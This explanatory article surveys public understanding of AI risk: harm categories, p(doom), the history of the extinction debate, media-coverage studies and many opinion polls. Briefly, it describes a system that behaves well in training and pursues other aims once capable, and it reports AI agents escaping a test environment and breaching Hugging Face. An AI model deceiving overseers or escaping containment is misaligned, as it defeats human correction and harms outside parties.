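# Public understanding of AI risk and why the size of the global risk is hard to state

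## What AI risk means and how it became a public subject

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility of harm from the development or use of AI systems. The harm can range from a fraud that costs one family its savings to human extinction. Until 2022, the most extreme outcomes interested mainly a small community of researchers and philosophers. In November 2022, the company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and within months newspapers and politicians were discussing whether AI could kill everyone. Nobody can yet say with authority how big the danger is. Experts' estimates range from almost zero to almost 100%, partly because people use the same words for different things.

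### Four kinds of harm

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, takes a definition of AI risk much like the one above from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that compiles 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Nobody can think with a list of 1,725 items, so writers on the subject sort the risks, often by cause. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, use three causes (misuse, misalignment and systemic effects) and treat accidents as something that makes all three worse. But crashes of self-driving cars and biased hiring software are among the best documented harms so far, which is a good reason to give malfunction a place of its own. That makes four kinds:

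- Misuse by people. Somebody sets out to do harm and AI makes it easier, as when a criminal has a model write malware.
- Malfunction. Nobody intends harm, but the system does its job badly: a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian.
- Loss of control. AI systems act against human wishes, and people can no longer stop or correct them. The standard example is a system that behaves well during training and pursues other aims once it is capable enough to get away with it.
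- Gradual social harm. No single system has to misbehave. Thousands of firms each replace some of their staff with software, every decision makes sense on its own terms, and the sum is mass unemployment, with power concentrated in the hands of whoever owns the systems.

These categories overlap. Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to involve several causes, and a malfunction in a sufficiently capable system can shade into loss of control.

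### Extinction, catastrophe and p(doom)

The severity of a risk is separate from its cause. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of an equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's future. Grey and Segerie include the permanent disempowerment of humanity and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove, though billions of people might still be alive in either case. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a blog post by a critic of the whole discussion, asks which outcomes are supposed to be "similarly bad" to extinction. The complaint is fair, because a probability of existential catastrophe includes the probability of extinction and can be much higher, so readers need to know which one a speaker means.

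A global catastrophe is harm on a worldwide scale short of extinction, but sources set very different thresholds for it. Grey and Segerie set theirs at roughly 10% of the world's population affected, or about 800 million people today. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports that an expert panel from the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a much lower threshold of more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, an amount that one very destructive hurricane can cause.

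P(doom) is the informal name for a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People share these numbers in interviews and on social media, often without a date or conditions, which can make them confusing to compare. For example, NDTV's article reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, gives a 10% chance that AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade. It then presents the MIT panel's estimate, also 10%, as less alarming. The panel's estimate covered five years, assumed that nobody introduces further safeguards, and used the panel's own threshold, which is about 8,000 times lower in deaths than the killing of all humans.

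### What "the global risk of AI" can refer to

The word "global" adds another ambiguity, because people who speak of the global risk of AI may mean any of three quantities.

People who talk about AI risk may mean the probability of one extreme event, such as human extinction before 2100. That probability does not include fraud or job losses.

Or they may mean the expected harm from all causes together, which is the sum of every possible outcome's probability multiplied by its size. Benthall gives a common formula for a single risk, R = H × E × V. H is the probability of the hazard, E (exposure) is the value of whatever stands in its way, and V (vulnerability) is how badly the hazard would damage it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 1% chance of an event that kills all 8 billion people and a 50% chance of accidents and attacks that kill one million. Extinction contributes 80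 million expected deaths and the accidents and attacks contribute 500,000, so extinction makes up more than 99% of the total. If the chance of extinction were 0.01% instead, it would contribute 800,000, about the same as the ordinary harms. The total therefore depends heavily on the probability of extinction, which is the number people know least about. It depends on that number even more if one counts everybody who would otherwise have lived before the sun burns out, which Benthall names as the largest possible exposure. He also sees a problem with H, because "AI" is a very imprecise name for a hazard.

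Finally, they may mean where AI ranks among world problems such as pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Ranking it doesn't require a probability. Two people can agree that AI belongs near the top even if one puts the chance of extinction at 1% and the other at 50%. The best-known public statement on AI risk gathered signatures by ranking the risk without giving a probability.

### From a small research community to the news

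The argument that AI could cause human extinction is much older than today's chatbots. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces its classic form to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, and breaks it into three steps. First, AI systems become good enough at AI research to improve themselves, and each improvement speeds up the next (an "intelligence explosion"). Second, this leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than all humans. Third, the superintelligence has goals that conflict with human ones, with lethal results (the "misalignment" that Grey and Segerie also list). For years the argument circulated among AI researchers and on the forums of effective altruism, a movement devoted to working out how to do the most good. It also had a technical literature, including an influential 2016 safety paper co-written by Paul Christiano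 and by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI experts to sign an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) recounts that the letter's signers called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, both signed, but no major laboratory paused.

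In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement whose signers wanted "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* lists Hinton and Bengio among the signers, along with the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis), the California congressman Ted Lieu and a former president of Estonia, Kersti Kaljulaid. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that the text was kept short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, which they had found hard to do. The organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, also wanted to avoid a long list of remedies because the signers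 didn't necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). The statement gave no probability of extinction and no account of how it would come about.

The phrase "existential risk" spread quickly. On June 8, 2023, a blogger at the University of Nottingham searched the newspaper database Nexis for articles that mentioned it alongside AI and found more than 2,000. That day, many papers reported that an adviser to the British prime minister had said AI could be powerful enough to kill many humans within two years.

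The next large public event was the 2025 publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The title is a fair summary of the thesis. Their colleague Aaron Scher put it more carefully in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), saying that if humanity builds superintelligence with its current methods and understanding, things will go catastrophically wrong. El Louadi replies that the thesis works mainly as a distraction from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies, and that a speculative investment bubble has inflated it further. Whether an idea is convenient for somebody has little bearing on whether it is true. His other point, that as of November 2025 there was only a hypothesis and nobody had demonstrated a probability, is harder to dismiss.

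In July and August 2026, the public learned that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, had broken into outside companies during tests. In the best-known case, some 700 agents built by OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which used material from the news agency AFP. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes two opposing camps, one that sees independent intelligences threatening human existence and one that sees overhyped business software with bad security. The article finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still considers them dangerous tools.

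Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, publicly replied that Coxon was correct.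 He estimated the risk at more than 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, echoed the account. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

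The headlines tended to drop a qualification that both men made. In the fuller text printed in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models is low. In a CNN interview reported in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon said that there is no risk of extinction right now, since the worst that current models can do is hack into something and damage infrastructure. Both men fear systems that don't exist yet and that might come from AI improving AI, so their claim is hard to check against anything current systems do.

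Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 about one million in its first two days. Lichtenberg, who made the comparison, doubts that the argument itself explains the gap. He points to the public's new hostility to data centres, which had primed people to think badly of the industry, and to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. This can happen with true and false warnings alike, so the number of views is not evidence for or against the post's warning. The attention did have political effects. Within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury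 minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Sceptics answered that the industry gains from such stories. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, had already argued in April that tobacco companies once defended themselves by sowing doubt about present harms, while AI companies fill the debate with future ones. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Coxon does not fit this view easily. He left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. That is decent evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong about superintelligence.

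### How much of the news is about danger

Several researchers have measured media coverage and found that AI and its risks get far more of it than they did before ChatGPT, and that extinction is a minor theme.

The longest series comes from Shen, who searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 for those containing at least one word from a list of AI terms and one from a list of risk terms. Matches rose from 0.31% of articles in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, about a 25-fold increase, and climbed especially sharply after 2022. The trend is more reliable than the level, because an article can contain both kinds of word without being about danger from AI. Shen then sorted the 7,787 matching articles into topics and mapped these onto the seven domains of the MIT repository. Four domains had enough news for a usable daily series: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors,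 and socioeconomic and environmental harm. The domain for safety problems and failures of the AI systems themselves, which includes loss of control, did not have enough.

The press now covers AI heavily. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, counted stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026 and found AI in about 10% of them, compared with about 2% for climate change. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared coverage before and after ChatGPT's release and found that the tone had become more cautious, at times even alarmist. But the study also found so large an increase in AI news overall that almost any AI-related subject would have received more coverage after November 2022 than before.

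Existential risk ranks low among the AI harms that the press writes about. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify and summarise the negative impacts mentioned in the articles, then classified the resulting 47,731 impacts into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risk came fifth, behind content safety and cognitive risks and ahead of only environmental risk. Paywalls and dead links kept the team from reading nearly three quarters of the articles they had selected, so the full set might give a somewhat different order. A much smaller study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), is consistent with this ranking. It classified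 Swedish articles by hand and found that after ChatGPT's release, articles on short-term risks increased most and those on long-term risks increased modestly, while the majority made no core argument about risk.

Evidence on what people look up or discuss for themselves is thinner. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) used Google Trends, which tracks the popularity of search terms, and found that interest in "AI" was flat until about December 2022 and then rose rapidly, in the United States and worldwide. Those searches were for AI in general, so they don't show whether people were afraid or curious. On r/ChatGPT, a forum for ChatGPT users, *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found scenarios of societal collapse or existential threat in 1.9% of early posts and 1.3% of those from April 2025, while posts about privacy rose from 0.8% to 2.6%. People who post there have chosen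 to use the product, so they may well worry less about AI than other people do. All of these counts end before July 2026, so they don't cover the Hugging Face attack or the reaction to Coxon's resignation.

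## Polls that ask the public directly

In the autumn of 2026, pollsters variously reported that 33%, 63% and 73% of Americans saw AI as a danger to the survival of humanity. Most of the gap comes from differences in the questions and the answer choices. The best way to find out whether people have become more worried is to start with a question that has hardly changed.

### Concern about AI in daily life rose in 2023

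The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks US adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the results of all six rounds:

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
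| Dec 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| Jul 31–Aug 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| Aug 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Jun 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Jun 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question was worded slightly differently. It used the term "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included an explanation of what they do. The wording has not changed since December 2022.

Pew surveyed 3,488 people in 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points at the 95% confidence level. This means that if Pew drew many samples of this size, about 95% of them would land within 1.8 points of the answer it would get by asking every adult. The difference between two polls contains the sampling error of both, so if each has this margin, the margin for the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, which is more than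 five times that margin, even if those two samples were no larger than the one in 2026. Since then the figure has gone from 52% to 50% and back to 52%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, gives larger samples for 2024 and 2025 (5,410 and 5,023 people), but they are not large enough for changes of 2 points to establish a trend.

The one rise came in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, when GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared. Pew's question can't separate the effects of these events from each other, or from the effect of people trying a chatbot. Britain seems to have had a similar shift. YouGov, an online polling company, had tracked fears about human survival there for six years, and in *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) it reported a sudden 10-point rise in the number of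 people who named AI as a top threat.

Most of the Americans who became "more concerned" in 2023 probably had mixed feelings before, since the "equally both" group shrank by 10 points and the "more excited" group by 5. Pew also found that the share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. Concern increased over those years too, but all of the increase had happened by August 2023.

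The overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has been flat since 2023, but it has changed a lot within some age groups. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Young people are no longer the least worried group. The margins of error are wider for single age groups than for the whole sample, but changes of 12 or 13 points are probably real.

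Expectations about jobs also worsened while the overall figure did not change. In 2024, 64% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and in 2026 71% did. Among those under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%.

Pew asks how people feel about AI in daily life, so somebody who worries about cheating in schools gives the same answer as somebody who expects human extinction. The series is good evidence that Americans became warier of AI in 2023, but weak evidence of how dangerous they think it is.

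### Gallup found an improvement, then a reversal

Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% said "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Trust that businesses will use AI responsibly rose for two years and then fell from 31% to 27%, which is still above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

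Pew, by contrast, found no meaningful improvement. But both polls' figures were almost the same in 2026 as in 2023. The trends differed only in the years between, when Gallup's figure fell by 9 points and Pew's by 2.

The reason may be that people answer one question with a judgment and the other with a feeling, but I can only guess, because nobody seems to have asked the same people both questions.

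Gallup asks people to weigh AI's effects on society, and in 2026, 52% answered that it does "equal amounts of harm and good". Someone who has found a chatbot useful may move to that answer from "more harm" and still feel more concerned than excited.

Gallup's 2026 figures are mostly back to their 2023 levels, with two exceptions. The share of adults under 30 who answered "more harm" rose from 30% in 2023 to 47%, which matches Pew's finding for that age group. Among all adults, 79% now expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 75% in 2023.

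Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a similar rise in pessimism over roughly the same year. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Quinnipiac's 55% is far above Gallup's 39%, but its published answers include no "equal amounts" category, so people with mixed views had to pick a side or give no opinion.

### Polls that name extinction

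YouGov has the longest run of American polls on extinction. It asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults it polled were very or somewhat concerned (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). YouGov found 43% that November, and MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reports 36% for the end of 2024. The figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), then 45% in a survey that ended on April 2, 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

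This number is therefore about where it started, after three years of rapid progress in AI. The dip in between is too large to be sampling error, since the margin for a difference between two polls of about 1,100 people is between 5 and 6 points. It also falls in the same period as Gallup's, which makes it more likely that Americans really were less worried for a while. YouGov recruits from people who have signed up to take surveys, and the margin of error doesn't account for how they differ from the wider public. This affects the level of worry measured in each poll more than the changes between polls, because the recruitment method has stayed the same.

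The most quoted figure comes from a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. YouGov (2025) asked how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true at some point in the future. For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered very likely and 34% somewhat likely; the combined figure is 53% because of rounding. The combined figure was 63% for the prediction that AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it.

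Several pollsters surveyed the public after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for the news outlet POLITICO from September 13 to 15. A typical headline was The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) gives the breakdown: 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The headline's majority includes the people who answered "moderate"; without them, the total is 37%.

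Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of the month, reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A Quinnipiac computer scientist commented that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to rate various risks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, the lowest figure for any risk it lists. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% to 24%).

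SmarterArticles concludes that the warnings in September "did move the numbers". They may have, but the post can't show this by comparing Public First's poll with older polls from other companies that asked different questions. The closest thing to a before-and-after test is a pair of polls on the speed of AI development. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of adults told Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two questions differ slightly, and Pew's respondents could also answer "not sure", but there is no sign of a jump.

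The public's wish to act also depends on which options a poll offers. SmarterArticles reports that 48% of Public First's respondents wanted a pause in AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll from the same month that found Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Both results can be right if many people who would prefer a slowdown choose a pause when a slowdown isn't an option.

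### Why the figures range from 27% to 73%

In a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll | Date | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | Oct 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat likely |
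| YouGov | Mar–Apr 2026 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 18% very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned |
| The Argument (Jain) | May–Jun 2026 | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |
| Public First (SmarterArticles) | Sep 2026 | Risk that AI someday destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sep 2026 | Concern about a threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
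| ABC/Post/Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | Oct 2026 | How high the risk of extinction is | 33% high |

The polls agree more than their headlines suggest. Where pollsters offered a very strong answer ("very likely", "very concerned", "almost certain"), between 17% and 20% of people chose it. In October, 33% saw a "high" risk, close to the 37% who told Public First in September that the risk was at least significant. This suggests that nearly a fifth of Americans hold the fear strongly and about a third think the risk is large. The remaining differences come from people in the middle, whom each pollster counts differently.

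Words such as "concerned" and "somewhat likely" make middling answers hard to interpret. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned because everyone's life is at stake, while someone who thinks extinction is probable may be unconcerned because it seems far away. Commenters on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that YouGov's concern question has features that probably bias the results. "Somewhat likely" is closer to a probability, but it could mean 60% to one respondent and 5% to another. Neither the Yahoo News question nor Public First's set a date, so a respondent may have had the year 3000 in mind.

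Leaving out "not sure" also raises the totals. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 18% of people chose that answer and 45% were concerned. Excluding the 18% raises the concerned share to 55%, slightly more than the 53% in the Yahoo News poll, whose published results have no "not sure" answer. The two polls used different questions, but the recalculation shows that omitting an option can be enough to turn a minority into a majority.

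Another problem is agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever statement an interviewer reads out. The Yahoo News list shows signs of it. While 63% thought it likely that AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. The two figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both predictions likely. Both could be true if a machine were no smarter than people but still too advanced to control, though it's doubtful that a quarter of Americans had that in mind.

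In April 2023, YouGov tested its question about extinction from AI after critics complained about the first poll. In that poll, people had read about AI overtaking human intelligence and about "profound risks to society and humanity" before they reached the question. In the new version, 1,000 adult citizens first answered questions about human extinction from any cause. The poll listed AI as one of nine possible causes and let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible. Again, 46% expressed concern, so the earlier questions had not created the concern.

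AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). But 25% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, so a good part of the concern about AI may be the kind that people express about any catastrophe a pollster mentions. One can't simply subtract the 25%, because some people may sincerely fear aliens, but it suggests how little "somewhat concerned" can mean.

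In the same test, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race before YouGov named any cause. When YouGov then named specific causes, 46% were concerned about AI and 66% about nuclear weapons. These answers are logically inconsistent, because extinction from one cause can't be more probable than extinction from all causes together. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more probable than the general event that contains it. In YouGov's separate survey on technology, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, again no more than the share who said so about AI.

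Another reason to keep questions about extinction apart from questions about daily life is that they give opposite results by age. In YouGov's test, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction from AI, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. In Pew's survey a few months later, 42% of the under-30s were more concerned than excited, compared with 61% of the oldest group. Young adults were also more worried about extinction of any kind, so AI explains only part of their answer to YouGov.

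Pollsters can also build an assumption into the question. Future of Life Institute (2025), the non-profit behind the pause letter, reports that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects good safeguards can agree with that, and "significant harm" covers much more than extinction. The finding can support an argument for safeguards, but it doesn't show how large the public thinks the risk is.

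Finally, respondents don't lose money if they are wrong, and they don't have to give anything up to show that they mean what they say. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as one of their top two. SmarterArticles argues that sincere beliefs lead to campaigns and protests, and notes that the largest protest on AI safety up to February 2026 drew about 300 people in London.

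This is decent evidence that the fear is shallow for most people who express it, but it isn't proof, because people also stay passive when they feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that people relate to the film "Terminator", but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Pollsters get a better idea of which fears are already on people's minds when they let people name dangers in their own words.

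### Why some countries worry less

Most international polls ask about AI products in general, not extinction, so they can show where people like AI but not where they fear extinction from it. The largest regular one is the AI Monitor from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Stanford HAI reports that 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. The share who said these products make them nervous also rose, to 52%. Both can rise because Ipsos asks about benefits and nervousness separately, whereas Pew makes people choose between them.

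North Americans and Europeans are generally less excited and more nervous about AI than people elsewhere. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, excitement outweighs nervousness. People in several European countries have become more positive about AI, though from a low level. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who see more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France.

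The way pollsters find respondents may account for some of the gap. Online surveys in poorer countries reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Stanford HAI warns of this problem in a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, whose Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. The Melbourne researchers found that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, but those controls can't make up for the absence of people who are offline. Sampling is a poor explanation for Singapore, because nearly everyone there has internet access.

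Ipsos asks people whether they agree or disagree with statements, and the tendency to agree might vary between cultures, but this is probably not the main reason for the gap. Such a bias would also lead people in the enthusiastic countries to agree that AI makes them nervous, and in China and Indonesia, where excitement is highest, fewer than half say it does.

People who use AI more are often more positive about it, but using it may not be the reason. More than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria told the Melbourne researchers that they regularly use AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51% of Americans who use AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, while only 26% of all Americans did. But people who like AI are more likely to use it, and Pew's measure of concern did not fall even though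 Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026 (after a small change in the question). In YouGov's 2023 test, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

Trust in government fits the pattern better. Only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country surveyed, compared with 81% of Singaporeans, 76% of Indonesians and an average of 54%. Similarly, within the United States, trust in businesses that use AI fell most among young adults, whose view of AI also worsened most in Gallup's polls. This is still only a correlation. People may trust their government with AI because they like AI, or they may answer both questions from a general sense of whether their country is doing well.

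In the median country of Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. People evidently distinguish between regulators, but the survey doesn't settle whether trusting a regulator makes them less afraid, because these figures include trust in foreign powers.

Expectations about work may matter too. In the Ipsos survey, 33% of Americans thought AI would make their own job better, compared with 40% of people worldwide. People in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were more hopeful about both their own jobs and the job market. This partly explains the enthusiasm, although hoping that AI will improve your job is already a large part of being optimistic about AI.

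The results from India are a reason to be cautious about explaining attitudes to AI by national character. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness about AI there rose by 14 points, the sharpest increase of any country in the Ipsos survey, while excitement rose by 2. Culture doesn't change that much in a year, so either Indians reacted to some event, or Ipsos surveyed a rather different group of them.

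## Open questions and experiments with the public

In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% of participants agreed with the statement "AI is likely to cause human extinction". Far fewer people mention AI when a survey asks an open-ended question about what could wipe out humanity.

People can agree with a statement they have never thought about before, because they only have to find it plausible. To name AI in answer to an open question about extinction, they have to connect the two themselves and think of AI before other possible causes. An open question therefore misses people who take the risk from AI seriously but think of another cause first, such as asteroids.

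### Who names AI without a prompt

The clearest comparison of the two methods comes from Britain. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults to list the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the British population, they estimated that 9% of adults would name AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Asteroids and other cosmic events got 25%.

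A year earlier, YouGov had given Britons a list of possible causes and let them pick up to three, and 17% picked AI. Climate change got only 38% in YouGov's poll, although a list might be expected to raise the figure for every risk. Part of the reason is that YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two causes each, while nearly everyone in the other survey named three. Fewer picks should have lowered YouGov's figure for AI too, but it was almost twice as high as in the other survey.

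Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, which they call speculative. People may not think of extinction from AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly. If the second explanation is right, more people may name AI just because the idea has become respectable, without anybody becoming more afraid.

Naming a cause also doesn't show how probable someone thinks it is, since a person who thinks all causes of extinction are very unlikely can still put AI among the top three. In an earlier American survey by the same organisation, Rethink Priorities, the median respondent gave a 15% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but the most common answer was about 1%.

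### The share of Americans who name AI has risen

The only series of this kind that covers the whole period since ChatGPT's release comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks. The Observatory asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. It counts respondents as "aware" if AI is anywhere on their list. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't.

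Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results of all five surveys ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). Each survey had about 300 respondents, so we can estimate roughly how much of each change could be due to chance. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two shares p₁ and p₂ is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/300 + p₂(1 − p₂)/300).

| Survey | Named AI | Change (points) | Margin for the change (points) |
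|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6.3 |
| August 2026 | 34% | +10 | ±7.2 |

Sampling error cannot easily explain the last two increases, but it could explain the one from 12% to 15%. The increase from 7% to 12% is borderline, because rounding alone could put it under the margin of error. The total rise of 27 points is far outside that margin.

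The Observatory also claims that the rise is speeding up, though it calls this more speculative. The share rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that. But the difference between those rates, 0.8 points a month, is smaller than its margin of error of about 1.1, so although the data are good evidence of a rise, they are weak evidence that it has sped up.

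The way the Observatory recruits respondents is a bigger worry than sampling error. It uses Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and these people may come across AI more than most. That makes the share of respondents who list AI unreliable. If Prolific's users have changed since 2022, that could also explain some of the trend. For example, some respondents may now paste the question into a chatbot, which could easily add AI to their lists.

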